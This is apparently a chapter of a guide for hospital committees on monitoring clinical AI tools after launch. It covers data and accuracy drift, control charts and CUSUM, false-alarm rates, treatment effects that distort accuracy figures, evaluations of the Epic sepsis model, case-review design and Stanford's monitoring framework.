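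A better study would have every patient use the chatbot but show the specialist its report for only a randomly chosen half. The analyst could then compare how often specialists reached the chatbot's diagnosis with and without seeing the report, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their hidden assistant. This would also separate the effect of the report from that of the interview, which may help patients explain their symptoms more clearly even if the specialist never reads the report.

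## Watching for change over time

A trial measures a tool's influence only while the trial runs. Afterwards the patients, the model and the staff can all change (this is called drift), so an alert that helped patients in its first year may do little for them in its third. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch, so most hospitals will have to write their own.

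### Drift in patients, models and staff

| What drifts | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and data | An outbreak brings in younger patients, or a laboratory changes its units | Ages, diagnoses, test results or the number of missing values change |
| The model's accuracy | A new treatment lowers the risk that goes with a given test result | Of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, only 10% deteriorate |
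| Clinicians' response | Staff tire of the alerts, or stop checking them | Overrides or time to action change although the alerts are much the same |

A change in the patients may leave the model as accurate as before. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for the data and for accuracy. The first asks whether the data differ from those before launch. The second asks whether

$$M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} > \tau$$

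where $M$ is the chosen measure of accuracy and $\tau$ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. It is practical to check the data first, because a hospital has today's test results today but may wait weeks for a diagnosis. Accuracy can also fall while the patients look the same, as in the example of the new treatment, so the committee should still check it at regular intervals.

A common measure of accuracy, the AUROC, can hide drift. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the true risks. If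 a model starts reporting half of every patient's true risk, its AUROC doesn't change, but a patient with a true risk of 30% is now scored at 15% and no longer reaches an alert threshold of 20%.

Language models can change without any action by the hospital. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of these differences may have been ordinary variation between runs, so a hospital that repeats a fixed set of questions every month should ask each one several times.

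Hospitals can get warnings of possible errors from some imaging tools before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that compares a brain-bleed detector with five other models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The system doesn't need access to the inner workings of the vendor's product. All six models could make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the detector is right.

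Drift in clinicians' response is the hardest of the three to interpret. Suppose a tool produces 200 alerts a week and the override rate falls from 60% to 45%. In this invented example, the fall has two possible causes:

| | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate | Wrong alerts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60% | 10 |
| Later, if the advice improved | 45 of 150 | 45 of 50 | 45% | 5 |
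| Later, if staff check less | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 45% | 40 |

If the override rate fell because the advice improved, staff now follow half as many wrong alerts as before, but if it fell because they check less, they follow four times as many. To find out which happened, the committee can have reviewers judge a sample of alerts from each period and then calculate the override rate for the wrong ones alone. About 30 wrong alerts from each period are enough to detect a fall in that rate from 90% to 60%.

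### How to build a control chart

A control chart helps a committee tell real change from ordinary weekly variation. An analyst would build one for the override rate as follows.

1. Choose a stable period as the baseline. Here staff override 60% of about 200 alerts a week.
2. Calculate how much the weekly rate should vary by chance. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points.
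3. Draw a line at 60% and limits three standard deviations on either side, at 49.6% and 70.4%.
4. Plot each week's rate, and recalculate the limits if the number of alerts changes. With only 50 alerts, they would be 39.2% and 80.8%.
5. Investigate any week that falls outside the limits.

A week at 52% therefore needs no explanation, but a week at 47% does. The formula assumes that each override is independent, which is probably wrong if one doctor who dismisses everything works every other week. If the baseline weeks vary more than the formula predicts, the analyst should base the limits on that variation instead.

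The chart is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If the true rate drops to 55%, only about 6% of weekly rates will fall below the lower limit, so the committee will wait 16 weeks on average for an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds such changes sooner because it adds up small differences. To watch for a fall from 60% to 55%, the analyst starts at zero and each week calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 57.5 - x_t)$$

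where $x_t$ is that week's override rate in per cent and 57.5 is halfway between the two rates. Suppose the alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds 12. Weekly rates of 55, 54, 56, 53 and 55 give sums of 2.5, 6, 7.5, 12 and 14.5, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although every one of those weeks was inside the limits of the ordinary chart. The average wait is between five and six weeks, with about as many false alarms for falls as before. A second sum can watch for rises.

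### Too many alarms

Even if nothing changes, about 0.27% of points will fall outside three-standard-deviation limits. A hospital with 70 tools, roughly the number at Inova, and three weekly measures for each would plot 10,920 points a year and could expect about 29 false alarms, if the measures are independent and roughly normal. A committee that investigates a false alarm every other week will soon start to ignore alarms, as tired nurses do with alerts.

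Wider limits would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. At 3.5 standard deviations, the hospital would have about five false alarms a year, but the average wait to detect the fall to 55% would grow from 16 weeks to about 47.

An analyst who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each week's new data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test sets its limits so that the total risk of a false alarm over the whole period of repeated checking stays below a chosen figure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients. A hospital that ran one such test for each of 70 tools would still expect up to seven false alarms in that time. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that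 are false, which suits a committee limited mainly by time for investigations.

Checking low-risk tools less often also reduces false alarms. If the hospital kept three weekly measures for each of its ten riskiest tools and one monthly measure for each of the other 60, it would have about six false alarms a year. It would notice problems with the 60 later, which is tolerable only if those tools really are low-risk.

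Some plans use fixed triggers. An example in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, calls for quarterly review and requires a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Fixed triggers are easy to understand, but the AUROC for a small patient group can fall below 0.72 by chance. The committee should check the confidence interval before concluding that the model has got worse.

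### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

A tool's accuracy figures can also fall because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those would deteriorate without treatment. Another 50 patients deteriorate without being flagged. If staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 50 cases, the records will show that the tool flagged 30 of the 80 patients who deteriorated, instead of 50 of 100.

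| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients the tool flagged) | 50% | 37.5% |

The model gave every patient the same score in both columns. Its measured precision and sensitivity fell because 20 patients it correctly flagged now count as false alarms.

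A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, an effect researchers call performativity. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model's true performance stayed the same. They warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that is helping patients.

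Updating may be the worse mistake, because it can remove the benefit without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose the tool in the example shows an alert when the predicted risk is at least 40%. Only 30% of the flagged patients in the new data deteriorated, so a model retrained on these data will estimate the risk for such patients at 30% and stop flagging them. That is their risk with early treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat them needs to know their risk without it. Without the alerts, staff will stop treating these patients early, and the 20 cases will return.

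Giving the model information about treatment doesn't reliably solve this. As Ansari and colleagues explain, sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, so an ordinary prediction model often associates treatment with danger. It then predicts a higher risk for the patients whom treatment has made safer.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to hide the alerts for a random subset of patients, as in the randomized designs already described, and measure accuracy in that group. But this can seriously harm patients. In the example, measuring precision to within about 10 percentage points would require hiding 100 alerts, and 20 patients would suffer a deterioration that an alert could have prevented. This remedy therefore best suits a tool whose benefit is still in doubt.

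A hospital can instead show every alert and adjust the figures for the effect of treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the tool changed the overall rate of the outcome, then calculate

$$\text{true precision} = \text{observed precision} + \frac{\text{fall in the outcome rate due to the tool}}{\text{share of patients flagged}}$$

If alerts lead staff to treat 10 more patients in every 100, and treatment lowers those patients' risk by 20 percentage points, the overall rate falls by 2 points. The correction then gives the right precision, $0.30 + 0.02/0.10$, or 50%.

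The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of what treatment does. The hospital would calculate a precision of 40% if it assumed that treatment lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, but 60% if it assumed 30 points. To estimate the effect from its own records, the hospital has to account for every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't, and no test can confirm that it has. The method worked well in the paper's simulations, but it handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction for each patient or hospital stay.

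An easier option is to watch figures that treatment affects less. In the example, 850 of the 900 unflagged patients (94.4%) stay well whether or not the flagged patients are treated. Ansari and colleagues show that this share, the negative predictive value, stays correct as long as the tool influences care only through its alerts. That condition fails if answering alerts takes nurses away from unflagged patients, or if doctors can see scores below the threshold. Feng and colleagues expect the measured value to be too high, because in their example clinicians see every patient's predicted risk and treat accordingly.

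The problem is smaller for tools that detect a condition the patient already has, because treatment can't change whether, for example, an artery was blocked at the time of the scan. But these tools can have a different problem, verification bias, when their output determines who gets a definitive test. If doctors biopsy only the lesions a tool marks, the hospital won't find the cancers the tool missed, and the tool's sensitivity will look better than it is.

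Feng and colleagues compared several ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment or doesn't. The researchers simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk and tested three criteria:

- whether average predictive values had fallen below a set level
- whether they had fallen in particular groups of patients
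- whether predictions had become overconfident in any group, given the care each patient received.

They tested each criterion on data from clinicians' free choices and on data from randomized follow-up, along with a naive version of the first criterion that ignored the effect of follow-up on readmission. The naive version was the fastest method when the risk rose for all patients, partly because precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other simulations it was among the slowest.

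Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence consistently detected the change best. Randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, who were fewer under free choice, but slowed it when the change affected the other patients. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor a model without withholding care from anyone.

However, the check works only if the model's probabilities were accurate for every group at launch and there are records of everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. An alarm is also harder to explain to a committee than a fall in precision. Ansari and colleagues add that such tests can detect a change without measuring its size, and that an earlier CUSUM method by Feng's group became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

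When a model's precision falls, even a committee without a specialist in these methods should check whether treatment of flagged patients rose and their outcomes improved over the same period. If both happened, the hospital shouldn't retrain the model until an analyst has allowed for the effect of treatment.

### Models that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A model can also look more accurate than it is because its inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. For example, if a sepsis model counts antibiotic orders as a warning sign, its risk score will rise after a doctor who suspects sepsis orders them.

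In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They measured the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
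|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. For predictions made before any such order, the model was no better than chance, and its precision was about the same as the share of all hospitalizations with sepsis.

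Part of the fall in AUROC came from having less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell further, which supports their view that it relied partly on clinicians' suspicions. Lactate tests are sometimes routine, so some of these orders may not have reflected suspicion of sepsis. Epic cited better patient outcomes in its reply, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Those improvements could still be real, since an alert that gives one doctor no new information may prompt a colleague to act.

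Other studies suggest that timing is a common problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median alert from the first version came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. A model that alerts five hours before a patient meets that definition could therefore still be two hours later than clinicians would recommend treatment.

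The Michigan and county studies both tested the first version of the Epic model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Counting only predictions made before clinicians' first relevant order lowered the second version's AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For correctly flagged patients, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The second version still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

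The alerts were live during this study, which could have made the model look better than it was. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as possibly infected only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts both, it can contribute to a sepsis diagnosis that is then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the alerts launched, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

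Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version in shadow mode at the Mass General Brigham health system. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't lower the AUROC. Excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75, although a measure of precision rose. The model therefore seems to do much more than repeat clinicians' suspicions, but how much more depends on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion.

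Dutta and colleagues also calculated accuracy week by week and found no drift over more than five months. However, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition mid-year could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift. The monitoring plan should therefore fix the definition and the method of calculation, and the analyst should recalculate earlier figures if either changes.

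The committee can apply Kamran and colleagues' test to its own tool by counting how many correct alerts appeared before any related order. It should also find out which version the hospital runs. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic's figures in the study by Wong and colleagues.

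## Reviewing cases and changing the tool

A control chart can show that staff override fewer alerts than they used to, but a committee usually has to read individual patients' records to find out why. The committee also needs to decide in advance what to do about any faults it finds. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to specific corrections.

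### Which cases to review

A committee that reviews only overrides will miss the wrong recommendations that staff followed. Overrides are convenient to review because the software already lists them and staff may have typed a reason. In Ward B of the earlier invented example, the tool made 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 were wrong. Staff overrode 106, but 94 of the recommendations they overrode were right. Reviewers who read only the overrides would conclude that staff reject good advice, and might train them to trust the tool more. They would never see the 88 wrong recommendations that staff followed, including 48 where the clinician had started with the right answer.

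A better sample draws on four groups:

- **Disagreements:** the clinician's provisional or final decision differed from the output. This group includes overrides and clinicians who changed their minds.
- **Agreements followed by harm:** staff followed the output, and the patient then had a complication or needed an emergency call.
- **Unflagged patients who deteriorated:** the tool gave no alert before a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death.
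- **A random set:** a computer picks from all the other eligible patients, including those for whom nothing seemed to go wrong.

Reviewing the random set reveals errors that did no visible harm. The committee also needs this set to estimate how common poor decisions are. For example, reviewers might read 60 cases from a month with 1,000 eligible patients. A patient who fits two groups goes into the smaller one.

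| Group | Patients | Cases reviewed | Poor decisions found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Agreements followed by harm | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorated | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 870 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 17 | 87 |

The reviewers found poor decisions in 28% of the cases they read, but the estimate for all patients is about 9%, because they deliberately included cases where poor decisions were likely. Half of that estimate comes from a single case in the random set of 20. With only one poor decision in that set, the true number among the 870 patients could be anywhere from 1 to about 217. At the same rate, six months of reviews would find 6 poor decisions in 120 random cases, and the range would narrow to between 16 and 92 patients a month.

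If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on a case, reviewing 60 cases a month takes 40 hours in total. Few hospitals have the staff time to do this for more than one or two tools. A hospital with less time should review fewer cases from every group but keep the random set.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Reviewers can anchor on the tool's output just as clinicians do. They are also likely to judge a decision more harshly if they know the patient died. A review should therefore reveal the facts in stages.

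1. Someone outside the review copies the record up to the moment of the decision, leaving out the tool's output, any mention of it and everything that happened later.
2. Two clinicians from the relevant specialty separately write down what they would do and which other choices they would accept.
3. They see the output and judge whether it was reasonable given what was known then.
4. They see what staff decided, and finally what happened to the patient.
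5. A third clinician settles any disagreement about whether the decision was acceptable, and someone asks the staff involved what influenced them.

In the Henderson case, a reviewer who saw the sepsis flag first might look for signs of infection and pay little attention to the dialysis catheter. If the reviewer saw only the low blood pressure and the catheter, they would have to decide about fluids without being influenced by the flag. Listing other acceptable choices also matters, because two good doctors may treat the same patient differently, and the review shouldn't count that as an error.

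### What a panel can learn from overrides

Overrides can still expose badly designed alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of conventional alerts, which follow fixed rules, at Mayo Clinic, a large US health system. Between January and June 2023, 11 of Mayo's about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

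The team took the most overridden alerts to an existing panel of more than 30 people, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. The team asked the panel why each alert was needed, why staff overrode it and whether it needed more work. The most overridden alert warned that nobody had verified which medications a patient took before admission. It fired 303,166 times in six months, or about 1,700 times a day, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. The panel blamed the alert's design, because pharmacists and physicians share this task and the alert appeared whenever a physician started before the pharmacist had finished.

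Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment when the patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses also could not act from the alert itself. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high overrides existed to satisfy regulators.

Overrides of an infection-control alert rose sharply in April 2023, and the panel couldn't explain why. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews revealed that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that bedside nurses thought checking isolation precautions was somebody else's job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff instead of interrupting nurses. Al Wahsh and colleagues say their approach improved the hospital's alerts, but they report no override figures from after the redesign.

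A hospital can use much of this method for AI. It can start with the few tools that interrupt staff most, ask staff why they ignore those tools, and check whether something else in the hospital changed. But it can't expect a panel to judge an AI tool as quickly. Mayo's panel could see from a rule why it misfired for almost everyone. An AI model may be right about one patient and wrong about the next, so the panel has to read individual cases.

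Mayo's team also excluded every alert that staff acted on. This hardly matters for a reminder to verify a medication list, because checking the list rarely hurts anyone. For a tool that proposes treatments, the same rule would exclude every case in which staff accepted a harmful suggestion.

### Whether disagreement identifies the AI's mistakes

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint that has not completed peer review, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a committee could use clinicians' disagreement to find where an AI is wrong. They studied a model that predicts death. It flagged hospital patients with a score of at least 25% so that their doctors would discuss goals for care with them. Hospitalists, doctors who specialize in treating hospital patients, could record whether they agreed with each alert. They disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830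 alerts that received a response between December 2020 and December 2024.

The researchers compared two ways of narrowing the flagged group. One kept only patients whose hospitalist agreed with the alert, and the other kept only those with a score of at least 50%. Both had an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days, only slightly better than chance. Excluding patients whose hospitalist disagreed therefore didn't meaningfully improve the prediction. It kept more of the patients who died than the higher threshold did, but also wrongly kept more of those who survived.

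This was a hard test, because the model had already removed the patients at low risk. The result may also overstate how accurate the hospitalists were. When they agreed with the model, patients were much more likely to have a documented conversation, a palliative care referral or a change in their resuscitation status, and some of these patients may then have chosen comfort care and died sooner.

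Committees should therefore not treat an override as proof that the tool was wrong, but the pattern of disagreement can still be useful. These hospitalists disagreed more often about younger patients, less severely ill patients and patients with certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. An analyst could check whether the model overestimates risk in those groups, and reviewers could check whether patients missed a conversation they would have wanted.

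### From finding to action

Once reviewers know what went wrong, the committee has to choose a remedy that fits the cause. The deadlines below are examples for a high-risk tool.

| Finding | Likely cause | Action | Owner | Deadline | Repeat measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs rest on old, missing or mislabelled data | Faulty data | Suspend the tool if the fault could harm patients, then repair the data feed | Informatician | Suspend the same day, repair within 2 weeks | Rerun stored cases, then check the data weekly for a month |
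| The tool ranks patients well but most alerts are false, or it misses too many cases | Wrong threshold | Set a new threshold after testing it on stored scores | Data scientist | 1 month | Precision, missed cases and alerts per shift after 3 months |
| Alerts appear after staff have acted | Late timing | Redesign the trigger, or retire the tool if it can't alert sooner | Clinical owner | 3 months | Share of correct alerts that come before the first related order |
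| Staff misread or overlook the output | Poor wording or layout | Redesign the screen | Informatician | 2 months | Errors among staff randomly assigned to the old or new screen |
| Staff reject advice that is right | Lack of trust | Train staff with the tool's local results and real cases | Senior frontline clinician | 2 months | Relative AI reliance in the next exercise |
| Staff follow advice that is wrong | Uncritical acceptance | Restrict use to cases where staff can easily check the output, and remove pre-ticked orders | Clinical owner | 1 week | Relative self-reliance, and harmful changes in the next case review |
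| Staff notice an error but carry out the order anyway | A protocol that leaves no room for refusal | Suspend the automatic order and rewrite the protocol | Clinical owner | Suspend the same day, rewrite within a month | Review of patients for whom staff used the new exception |
| Care doesn't improve after two corrections | The tool has no useful effect | Retire the tool | Committee chair | A date set at launch | Quality of care without the tool after 3 months |

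Several causes can produce the same finding. If staff override 90% of alerts, reviewers should first check whether the overridden alerts were right. If most were wrong, the problem lies in the data, the threshold or the model. If most were right, reviewers should check whether the alerts arrived in time and whether staff understood them. Distrust is a reasonable explanation only after reviewers have ruled out these other causes. A hospital that skips these checks may choose staff training because it is easy to arrange, but training won't correct inaccurate alerts.

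Some remedies involve a trade-off that a committee can't settle with data. Suppose a sepsis tool produces 100 alerts a week, 12 of them correct. Raising the alert threshold would reduce this to 50 alerts, 10 of them correct. Precision would rise from 12% to 20% and nurses would answer half as many alerts, but two patients a week would lose a correct warning. The clinical owner, the nurses and the patient representative should all have a say in whether that trade-off is acceptable.

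Before changing the tool, the committee should decide which measurement it will repeat afterward, and it should keep the definition the same. Comparing the result with those from wards that kept the old version helps the committee avoid mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the change.

A committee can easily record a finding and then fail to act on it unless it makes someone responsible and sets a deadline. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from interviews that most institutions and research groups monitored their models ad hoc. One clinical informaticist said their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had started with an annual check. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* cites a systematic review of 25 clinical AI frameworks, which found that the frameworks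 covered planning more often than later action.

Retiring a tool is particularly easy to postpone. The Digital Medicine Society recommends an escalation plan in which a hospital pauses a tool, recalibrates it and finally retires it. This order makes sense for a model whose probabilities have drifted, but recalibration won't fix a bad protocol. For systems that keep changing and that nobody can monitor properly, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses, under which permission to use a tool expires after a short period unless the tool passes validation again. A hospital could apply such a clause to any high-risk tool, so that its sponsor has to argue for keeping it. The same framework calls for a plan to remove a failing tool safely.

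### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care in California has a framework for making these decisions in advance. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, explain how to write a monitoring plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they will do. The framework covers both traditional and generative AI, and has three parts:

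- **System integrity** is about whether the software runs properly. Staff track uptime and errors, and look for unintended effects of changes to other computer systems.
- **Performance** is about whether the output stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore the input data, changes.
- **Impact** is about whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

A tool can pass one part of a review and fail another, and each problem usually needs a different person to fix it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organizations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. These three could take charge of impact, performance and integrity respectively.

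One of Stanford's models looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow, usually to the legs. Tsering (2025), in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, describes the workflow, which began on 15 May 2025:

1. The model uses diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions to pick out primary care patients who are likely to have the disease.
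2. The clinic asks these patients about symptoms, either online or when they arrive for an appointment.
3. If a patient has symptoms, the primary care doctor gets a notification.
4. The doctor refers the patient to the vascular clinic if appropriate.
5. The patient has a painless test that compares blood pressure in the ankle or toe with blood pressure in the arm, and then sees a specialist.

Stanford's monitoring plan for this model covers all three parts of the framework. The plan below is a worked example for the same workflow, and its measures, limits, dates and owners are not Stanford's.

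| Part | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of eligible patients with an up-to-date score | Weekly | Data engineer | Below 98%, repair the feed; below 90%, stop contacting patients until it works |
| Integrity | Share of records without recent prescriptions or laboratory results | Weekly | Data engineer | If it doubles, check for changes to the pharmacy and laboratory systems |
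| Performance | Share of tested patients who have the disease | Every 3 months | Data scientist | Below 25%, raise the threshold or retrain the model |
| Performance | Share of a random sample of unflagged patients who have the disease | Every year | Data scientist | Above 5%, lower the threshold or retrain the model |
| Impact | Share of flagged patients whom staff asked about symptoms | Monthly | Primary care manager | Below 80%, ask at every appointment |
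| Impact | Share of referred patients who had the test within 60 days | Monthly | Vascular clinic manager | Below 70%, add appointments or slow the notifications |
| Impact | Share of newly diagnosed patients who started recommended treatment within 90 days | Every 6 months | Clinical owner | Below 60% after two corrections, retire the tool |

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients. Staff ask 600 of them about symptoms, 240 have symptoms, doctors refer 180, the clinic tests 90 in time, and 45 have the disease. The model's precision looks good, since half of the tested patients have the disease. But the workflow falls short of two impact limits, because staff asked only 60% of flagged patients and the clinic tested only 50% of those referred. A more accurate model would not help the 400 patients whom staff did not ask about symptoms. If staff asked 900 patients and the percentages at later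 steps stayed the same, the clinic would find about 68 cases instead of 45. If it also tested everyone referred, it would find 135.

The yearly sample of unflagged patients is expensive, but the workflow otherwise tests only patients whom the model has flagged, so the hospital needs the sample to avoid verification bias. The plan leaves out how many of the 45 patients would have been diagnosed anyway. The hospital could estimate this by randomly choosing which patients' doctors to notify first.

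OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper by Keyes and colleagues, describes a similar problem at Stanford. It reports that a review of the artery-disease model found process measures below the required level, and that workflow changes then led to more patients being assessed. The summary gives no figures, so other hospitals can't tell how much the changes helped.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, described how the organization decides what counts as a benefit. Before starting a project, Stanford assesses its "hard" value, such as shorter stays or fewer readmissions, and its "soft" value. For example, it uses AI scribes because they let doctors give patients better attention, even though doctors don't see more patients. Sharp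 also said part of the challenge is to identify unsuccessful uses quickly and end them. This is easier if the sponsor has committed to a measure at the start. Otherwise, a sponsor whose tool failed to shorten stays could argue that it improved morale instead.

The framework is in active use, but Keyes and colleagues describe one academic medical centre's experience, which can't show that the framework helps patients do better. They acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with limited resources and that different parts of a hospital may define success differently.

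### Why user comments can mislead

Committees can find faults with little effort by reading users' comments, but comments are a poor measure of how common those faults are. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, which listens to consultations and drafts updates to the patient's record. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Canvas Medical. They analysed 107 comments from September to December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

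Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their corrections improved the software. But clinicians chose when to comment, so the comments are not a random sample of uses. In the invented example below, the software makes the same number of errors in December as in September.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Notes drafted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notes with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Comments reporting an error | 22 | 6 |
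| Positive comments | 4 | 9 |
| Other comments | 2 | 5 |
| Error reports as a share of comments | 79% | 30% |

Clinicians may have got tired of reporting errors, or learned to correct them without comment. Those who disliked the software may have stopped using it. Shah and colleagues warn that enthusiastic early users may be overrepresented.

The study also includes better evidence that Hyperscribe improved. The researchers tested seven versions on the same 823 cases, using criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The median score was 83% to 84% for the first four versions and about 95% for the last three. The score rose when the team switched to newer underlying language models. Earlier versions with revised instructions and data formats had scored no better than the original. Hyperscribe therefore probably improved, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the new models contributed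 more than changes to the instructions or data formats alone.

Comments are much more useful read individually than summarized as a percentage. One clinician reported that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, and the team traced the fault to vague instructions about who was speaking. The paper cites the mixing of data between patients, which had no clear cause, as an example of an issue that needed longer investigation. In a percentage, that report counts the same as a complaint about the pause button. A committee should read every comment for possible harm, report errors per 1,000 uses, and get its error rate from a random audit of notes.

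### Targets for acceptance

Setting a target for how often staff accept a tool's advice can create the over-reliance that the committee is trying to detect. If a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a perfect clinician would accept 90% of its recommendations. To reach a target of 95%, staff would have to accept at least 50 wrong ones. A target of 85% isn't safe either, because staff could meet it while accepting all 100 wrong recommendations and rejecting 150 right ones.

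The problem is worse for a sepsis tool whose alerts are right 12% of the time. A hospital can reasonably expect nurses to examine every patient the tool flags, since an examination does little harm. But if "accepting" an alert means giving antibiotics, any acceptance rate above 12% requires treating people who don't have sepsis. The committee should therefore set targets only for steps that are appropriate even when the alert is false.

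A target for acceptances also makes the count unreliable, because staff who know that managers are counting can click "accept" and then do something else. The committee would then lose one of its few signs that staff distrust the tool.

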